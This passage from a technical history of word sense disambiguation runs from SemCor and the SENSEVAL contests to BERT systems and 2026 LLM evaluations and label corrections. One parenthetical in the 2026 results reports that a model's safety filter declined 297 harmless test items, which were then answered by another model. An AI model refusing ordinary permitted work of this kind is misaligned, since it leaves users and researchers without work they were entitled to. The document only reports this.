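Labelled examples were scarce. SemCor's labels cover about 33,000 senses, with an average of fewer than seven examples each, whereas Yarowsky had thousands of occurrences of a typical word. The labels were also unevenly distributed, and Kilgarriff counted only 83 words with more than 100 labelled occurrences. In *Recent Trends in Word Sense Disambiguation*, Bevilacqua, Pasini and colleagues (2021) reported that SemCor covers 22% of WordNet's synsets and noted that its texts, which date from the 1960s, contain no example of "mouse" in the computer sense.

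Researchers tried to get more labels from translations, as Gale and colleagues had done with the Canadian debates. Kaveh Taghipour and Hwee Tou Ng used English and Chinese versions of United Nations documents to label more than 900,000 word occurrences automatically. But the labels covered only 3,730 senses, and adding them to SemCor raised IMS's score by less than half a point on the large test set described below.

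The baseline of always choosing a word's most common sense was hard to beat because most words have one dominant sense. A program with little evidence about the rarer senses usually scores better by guessing the common one. How evenly a word's uses are divided among its senses matters more to a program's score than the number of senses does. In SENSEVAL-1, "slight" and "generous" each had six senses, but the uses of "generous" were spread much more evenly among them. Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig measured this spread by its entropy, which is higher when the senses are closer to equally common. Across the test words, supervised systems' scores had a correlation of −0.70 with entropy and −0.25 with the number of senses.

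The third obstacle was the answer key. The adjective "national" has seven senses in WordNet 1.7.1, and two of them have these glosses:

- Sense 2: "limited to or in the interests of a particular nation"
- Sense 3: "concerned with or applicable to or belonging to an entire nation or country"

Snyder and Palmer inferred that the first is for contrasts with "international" and the second for contrasts with "local", though neither gloss mentions a contrast. In six of the seven occurrences in the SENSEVAL-3 texts, one annotator chose sense 2 and the other chose sense 3. In many sentences there may be no right choice between them. WordNet can also lack a sense that annotators need. Palmer and colleagues found no sense of "call" that fit "The restaurant is called Marrakesh", only related ones such as giving something a name. They also found that "play", with 35 senses, was fairly easy to label,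 while "replace", with four, was difficult.

A program can score higher than the rate at which human annotators agree, although many researchers treated that rate as a ceiling. Programs are scored against an answer key in which a third person has settled the annotators' disagreements. If two annotators each match the key 85% of the time, their mistakes are independent and they never choose the same wrong sense, they will agree with each other only about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Agreement of 72.5% therefore leaves room for higher scores. But when annotators disagree over senses like those of "national", the choice in the key is arbitrary, and a program can match it only by luck or by learning the habits of the people who made the key.

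### Do word senses exist?

Kilgarriff thought that dividing the dictionary better would not solve the problem. In *I Don't Believe in Word Senses* (1997), published the year before he ran SENSEVAL-1, he argued that the basic facts about a word are its occurrences in texts. A lexicographer sorts these into clusters of similar uses and calls each cluster a sense. The boundaries between clusters depend on the purpose of the sorting, so in his view a word has no senses independent of a purpose. A translator into French must separate the medical and illegal uses of "drug", which French calls "médicament" and "drogue", but need not separate the two meanings of "interest".

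The argument undermines the use of one general-purpose dictionary to measure how well programs understand words, because nobody may need the distinction that a program fails to make. WSD is still possible, since a program can choose between "médicament" and "drogue" and its users can check whether it chose well. Kilgarriff accepted that some words are straightforward. "Pike" is either a fish or a weapon, and a few neighbouring words usually settle which. "Application", by contrast, can mean a form or the act of applying, and many sentences fit both. He hoped that SENSEVAL would show how many words were like "pike" and how many were like "application".

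Some researchers responded by merging senses that were hard to tell apart. For SENSEVAL-2, Palmer and colleagues sorted the senses of each test verb into groups, and human agreement rose to 90% from between 70% and 80%, though they had also relaxed the marking so that one label could match either half of a double label. SENSEVAL became SemEval in 2007 because its tests had spread to other questions about meaning. In *SemEval-2007 Task 07*, Navigli, Litkowski and Hargraves (2007) presented an all-words test with coarser senses. They had used a program to merge WordNet senses that corresponded to the same broad sense in the *Oxford Dictionary of English*, then checked the results by hand. Another all-words test that year kept WordNet's fine senses. The two researchers behind IMS were part of a Singapore team that entered both tests.

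| SemEval-2007 all-words test | Most-frequent-sense baseline | Singapore team's system |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 51.4% | 58.7% (second place; the winner had 59.1%) |
| Coarse-grained | 78.9% | 82.5% (first place) |

The comparison is rough because the two tests used different texts, but the baseline's score rose more than the system's. The system eliminated 15% of the baseline's errors in the fine-grained test and 17% in the coarse-grained test. Most of the improvement from under 60% to over 80% therefore came from making the task easier.

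Coarser senses also resolve only part of Kilgarriff's objection. They remove distinctions that annotators cannot apply reliably, but they are still one dictionary's divisions, chosen without a particular use in mind. A merged sense may combine two meanings that a translator needs to separate. Palmer and colleagues advised against labelling a corpus with groups alone because senses in the same group can differ in ways that matter. According to Bevilacqua and colleagues, coarser inventories had still not become mainstream by 2021, partly because their coverage was limited.

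### One test set for all

By the 2010s, comparing systems had become difficult again. The tests used different versions of WordNet, and teams reported results on whichever ones they chose. Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli dealt with this in *Word Sense Disambiguation: A Unified Evaluation Framework and Empirical Comparison* (2017). They converted five all-words tests to WordNet 3.0 and a single format, which gave 7,253 items in total:

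| Test | Items | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SENSEVAL-2 (2001) | 2,282 | all four parts of speech |
| SENSEVAL-3 (2004) | 1,850 | news, editorial and fiction |
| SemEval-2007, fine-grained | 455 | nouns and verbs only |
| SemEval-2013 | 1,644 | nouns only, from 13 documents |
| SemEval-2015 | 1,022 | medicine, mathematics and computing, and social issues |

The conversion removed auxiliary verbs and corrected some labels, so the new scores cannot be compared with those from the original contests. On the converted SENSEVAL-3 items, the first-sense baseline scores 66.2%, more than the winning system did in 2004. Other researchers later corrected more of the labels.

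Raganato and colleagues then ran the main types of system on all five tests, training every supervised one on the same data. With SemCor as the training data, the F1 scores on the whole set were:

| System | F1 on all 7,253 items |
|---|---|
| Lesk, with glosses of related senses added | 48.7% |
| Lesk, comparing words by similarity of meaning | 63.7% |
| Most-frequent-sense baseline | 64.8% |
| IMS | 68.4% |
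| Context2Vec, a neural network | 69.0% |
| IMS with word embeddings in place of surrounding words | 69.6% |

Word embeddings are lists of numbers that a program computes from large amounts of unlabelled text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. They let the second Lesk variant connect words like "ink" and "write" without an exact match, which raised its score by 15 points but left it below the baseline. Adding them to IMS raised its score by about one point. Context2Vec computed a list of numbers for the whole context of a word, then chose the sense whose labelled contexts were most similar.

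All the supervised systems relied heavily on each word's most common sense. IMS chose it for more than 75% of the items, although it was correct for only about 65%. Verbs were the hardest, averaging 10.4 candidate senses per item, compared with 4.8 for nouns. WordNet lists 22 senses for the verb "keep", six of which involve possession. No system got more than 58% of the verbs right.

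## Contextual embeddings and large language models, 2018 to 2026

The word embeddings that researchers added to IMS gave each word one vector, or list of numbers, so "play" had the same vector in "play a song" and "play tennis". Contextual embeddings, which came into wide use in 2018, give a word a new vector each time it occurs.

### A new vector for each occurrence

In 2018, Google released BERT, a neural network trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the rest of the passage. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusted the network's weights to make the correct word more likely. Nobody had to label word senses for this training, because the original text supplied the correct words.

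To process a sentence, BERT starts with a stored vector for each word, which is the same for every "pen", and adds numbers that mark the word's position. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer combines the vector for "pen" with a weighted average of information from the other words. The weights depend on which words are present, so "ink" may contribute most to the vector for "pen" in one sentence and "sheep" in another.

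Because the network uses word position, "pen" gets different vectors in Bar-Hillel's two sentences about the pen and the inkstand, but this difference does not guarantee the right sense. Occurrences of a word in the same sense tend to have similar vectors, though Navigli noted in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (2026) that very fine senses do not always separate.

### Choosing the nearest sense

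Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *Language Modelling Makes Sense*, turned these vectors into a simple WSD system. They ran SemCor through BERT, which gave a vector c of 1,024 numbers for each labelled word, and averaged the vectors of each sense's n examples:

v(sense) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

For a new occurrence, the program computes its vector and chooses the sense whose average points in the most similar direction. It measures this by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

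cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (|c| × |v|)

Here c · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |c| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each. If two labelled examples of the writing tool have the vectors (4, 0) and (4, 2), their average is (4, 1). If two labelled examples of the enclosure have the vectors (1, 3) and (1, 5), their average is (1, 4). A new "pen" with the vector (2, 3) has a cosine of 11 / (√13 × √17), or 0.74, with the writing tool's average and 14 / (√13 × √17), or 0.94, with the enclosure's, so the program chooses the enclosure.

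SemCor has examples of only 16% of WordNet's senses. Loureiro and Jorge filled the gaps by averaging the vectors of related senses, starting with synonyms and using broader categories where necessary. This raised the F1 score on the Raganato test set from 68.9% to 73.8%. Adding vectors computed from the glosses raised it to 75.4%, almost six points above the best system in the 2017 comparison. With ELMo, an earlier contextual network, the version without glosses reached 68.1%, so much of the improvement came from BERT.

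### Matching sentences with glosses

BEM, which Terra Blevins and Luke Zettlemoyer introduced in 2020, uses two copies of BERT. One computes a vector for the ambiguous word in its sentence, and the other computes a vector for each candidate gloss. The program takes the dot product of the word's vector with each gloss vector and chooses the gloss with the highest score. Training on SemCor adjusts both networks so that the correct gloss scores higher than the others.

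Using glosses helps BEM with rare senses because every sense has a gloss, even if it has no labelled examples. SemCor has no examples of the computer sense of "mouse", but BEM's networks can learn from other words how to match a gloss about a device to a sentence about using one. Unlike Lesk's program, BEM does not need the gloss and the sentence to share any words.

EWISER, also from 2020, built WordNet's links between senses into the network and was the first system to pass 80%. ConSeC, from 2021, treated WSD as a reading-comprehension question in which the program must pick out the right gloss, and reached about 83%.

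### Large language models take the test

Large language models such as GPT-4o also learn by predicting words, specifically the next word of a text, and are then trained further to follow instructions. A researcher can test one on WSD without training it for the task, by giving it a sentence and a list of definitions and asking which definition fits.

Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, used a corrected version of the Raganato test set. Marco Maru and colleagues produced it in 2022 by fixing labels and removing the SemEval-2007 items and words with only one sense, which left 4,917 items. They also collected a hard subset of 476 items that every supervised system they tried got wrong.

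| System | Whole test | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent-sense baseline | 65.2% | not reported |
| BEM | 79.5% | 0.0% |
| ConSeC | 83.0% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 45.6% |

GPT-4o and ConSeC have close scores on the whole test, but GPT-4o scores far higher on the hard subset. That gap is partly due to selection, since Maru's team chose those items because supervised systems had failed on them. ConSeC did better than GPT-4o on the remaining items.

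On 1,000 newly labelled news sentences, GPT-4o scored 84.3% and ConSeC 82.2%. This is a fairer sign that the language model was more adaptable, because GPT-4o could not have memorised the new labels.

Meconi and colleagues also asked an expert in lexical semantics to label 400 random items from the main test. The expert scored 91.25% and GPT-4o 82.5%. Some of GPT-4o's errors were plain mistakes, such as taking "men" to mean human beings in general in a sentence about "five men and women" ringing church bells. But when models explained a word's meaning in their own words instead of choosing from a list, human judges accepted up to 98% of the explanations, so choosing WordNet's preferred gloss was evidently harder than understanding the word.

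GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have closed most of that gap. The best of them score about 92% on the 2022 labels.

### Correcting the answer key

At that level, mistakes in the labels matter as much as mistakes by the models. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, looked for mistakes in Maru's version of the test. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on all 4,917 items and selected the 363 items where at least six variants' answers differed from the label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed those items independently, without seeing the existing label or the models' answers. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the label. Otherwise, the team removed the item.

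The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. In one sentence, American companies had won stakes in two of ten "auctioned fields". The old label for "fields" was the sense for cleared farmland, but all three lexicographers chose the sense for a region with something valuable underground, such as an oil field. Other changes were much finer, such as replacing the label for "week" in "the past week", a sense that requires the seven days to start on a Sunday.

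Philippov and colleagues then scored each system's answers on the remaining 4,861 items against three successive sets of labels, keeping the answers the same. The last column groups WordNet's senses into broader ones.

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels | 2026 labels, coarse senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 98.7% |
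| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 93.9% |
| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| Most-frequent-sense baseline | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 76.6% |

About 70% of what had looked like GPT-5.5's errors were therefore disagreements with labels that people later changed. Most of the remaining errors involved fine distinctions between senses, since only 1.3% of its answers were wrong with coarse senses. The differences among the top three models are too small to be statistically reliable. (Claude Fable 5's safety filter declined 297 items, so another Claude model answered those.)

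GPT-5.5 helped choose which labels the lexicographers reviewed, which may have inflated its score. They did not review labels it agreed with, so the review could raise its score in many places and lower it in few. After the review, 190 of its answers went from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. But Claude Fable 5, which was released after the labels were selected, gained 3.3 points from the 2026 corrections, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. The 2022 corrections, which Maru's team made before any of these models existed, accounted for more of the rise, adding 6.4 points to GPT-5.5's score.

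The selection would also have missed any mistake shared by a model and the old label, and the team did not check a random sample of the undisputed items. Five other model families unanimously disputed only 16 of the 4,554 unreviewed labels, but they may make the same mistakes as GPT-5.5.

The task was also easier than understanding a text unaided, because the prompt supplied the candidate senses. A model did not have to notice when WordNet lacked the right sense, and the team removed items for which at least two lexicographers could not find an answer. One removed item was a wish that political leaders were "mute", a word that WordNet defines only as unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. Averages over news and similar texts also do not show separately how models handle sentences like "The box was in the pen", where the nearby words help little without knowledge of sizes.

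The high scores depended little on the order in which the prompt listed the senses. The list ran from most to least frequent, so always choosing the first sense would have scored 61.6%. When the team shuffled the list, that strategy would have scored 25.2%, but five leading models lost only 0.23 points on average. Longer passages also helped little. Adding five sentences before the target sentence and one after it raised the scores of two versions of Google's Gemma 4 by less than one point each, so for these models most of the words that count towards Weaver's N are in the target sentence.

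### Where experts disagree

On the 363 disputed items, all three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense only 35.5% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.54, which is usually considered moderate. In one item, a court had found "no evidence" that passion had driven a jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", and the third chose the legal sense because the sentence was about a court ruling.

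With coarse senses, three-way agreement rose to 63.1% and kappa to 0.74. On the 307 disputed items that stayed in the test, the top three models matched the new labels 65 to 68% of the time with fine senses and about 87% with coarse ones. Statistically, these models agreed with the lexicographers less than the lexicographers agreed with one another when the senses were fine, and about as much when they were coarse.

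Merging senses in any way raises scores, since it can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. Philippov and colleagues therefore also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. This raised the models' scores on the hard items by 9 to 10 points, about half as much as the real grouping did. The real grouping belongs to Glite, the language-learning company where most of the team work, but three public groupings also raised the scores, to between 78% and 81%.

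These agreement figures cover only the most contested 7% of the test, so they do not measure how well experts agree on ordinary text. They do support part of Kilgarriff's objection to word senses, which is that some items have no single answer, even for experts who have the full sentence and the full list of senses.

In 2019 Mohammad Taher Pilehvar and Jose Camacho-Collados introduced Word-in-Context (WiC), a test that involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Nobody has to choose from a list of dictionary senses, but someone still has to decide how different two uses must be to count as different meanings. For example, a sports club and a club that makes administrative decisions are both organised groups, so either answer is defensible.

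In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3, Mistral and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, all much weaker than the leading models of 2026. When the models explained their reasoning first, they chose the right coarse sense of a single word 92.7% of the time on average, but got only 78.5% of the coarse WiC pairs right. Listing the possible senses raised the WiC score to 84.9%. In most of the errors, the models judged two uses to be different when the answer key marked them as the same.

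Human annotators then examined samples of the errors and judged that the model had been right in 76 of 140 fine-grained cases and 39 of 120 coarse-grained ones. Most cases had only one annotator, who saw the model's explanation before judging and may have been swayed by it. Annotators found that the model had misunderstood the word in 19 of the fine-grained cases and 54 of the coarse-grained ones, so disagreement over how finely to divide senses explains only some of the failures.

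### Better labels for old systems

Errors in the test labels raised the question of whether SemCor, the training data, had similar errors. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel the whole corpus for $866. The new labels differed from the old ones in 21% of cases overall and 30% for verbs. The team then retrained BEM and ConSeC on the new labels without changing either model's design.

| System and training labels | Original test labels | 2022 test labels |
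|---|---|---|
| BEM, original SemCor | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| BEM, relabelled SemCor | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| ConSeC, original SemCor | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| ConSeC, relabelled SemCor | 84.1% | 87.6% |

After retraining, the systems matched the original human test labels more often, which they should not have done if GPT-5.5 had merely passed on its own biases. Accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points on words used in a sense other than the first one in WordNet, and fell slightly on first senses. SemCor's annotators had apparently chosen the first sense too readily, and systems trained on their labels had learned to do the same. Part of the long plateau in WSD scores was therefore due to the training labels.

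### Is WSD obsolete?

Navigli sets out a case for calling WSD obsolete. Language models now translate, summarise and answer questions without a separate program to label word senses, because they resolve ambiguities while doing the larger task. Adding such a program would usually bring no benefit.

He nevertheless rejects the conclusion, mainly because models do worse on rare senses, in specialised subjects and in languages other than English. Some of his evidence comes from DiBiMT, a translation test of English sentences, each containing an ambiguous word. People have checked which translations of that word are right and wrong in languages including Chinese, German, Italian, Russian and Slovene. GPT-4 translated the word acceptably about 70% of the time, and about 60% in some languages. Kilgarriff's complaint about distinctions that nobody needs doesn't apply to this test, because mistranslating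 these words misleads the reader.

Navigli also cites an experiment in which Yae and colleagues replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one but kept the original senses as options. GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 70% to about 56%, which suggests that it relied partly on what it had learned about the word in training. However, human readers would also be unable to use their knowledge of the word, and the experiment did not test them for comparison.

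Navigli's evidence on rare senses in English comes from older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3), and the later scores from Philippov and colleagues allow for less bias towards common senses. WordNet's first sense is correct for 61.6% of their items. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% overall, so even if it got all of those items right, it must have got at least 88% of the others right. These other senses are not all rare, but a system that habitually fell back on the most common sense could not score so high.

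The case for other languages is stronger, though mixed. The DiBiMT figures are for a 2023 model, and a small Llama model that Basile and colleagues trained for WSD averaged 84.7% across several languages, close to its 86.5% in English. But Philippov and colleagues tested only English, so their results cannot show that newer models have closed the gap in other languages.

Navigli proposes keeping WSD as a diagnostic test even if it disappears as a component. The standard English test is now of limited diagnostic use because it barely separates the best models, and harder tests would need to concentrate on rare senses and other languages. WSD is also still used as a component where the product depends on the sense labels. Glite, for example, teaches English one sense at a time and needs to label the words in many film subtitles. At 2026 prices, labelling a million words costs about $10,700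 with GPT-5.5 at its highest setting and about 13 cents with Glite's own system, an updated version of BEM trained on the relabelled SemCor. Glite's system scores 90.5% on the 2026 labels, although that score may be slightly inflated because GPT-5.5 helped produce both its training data and the test.
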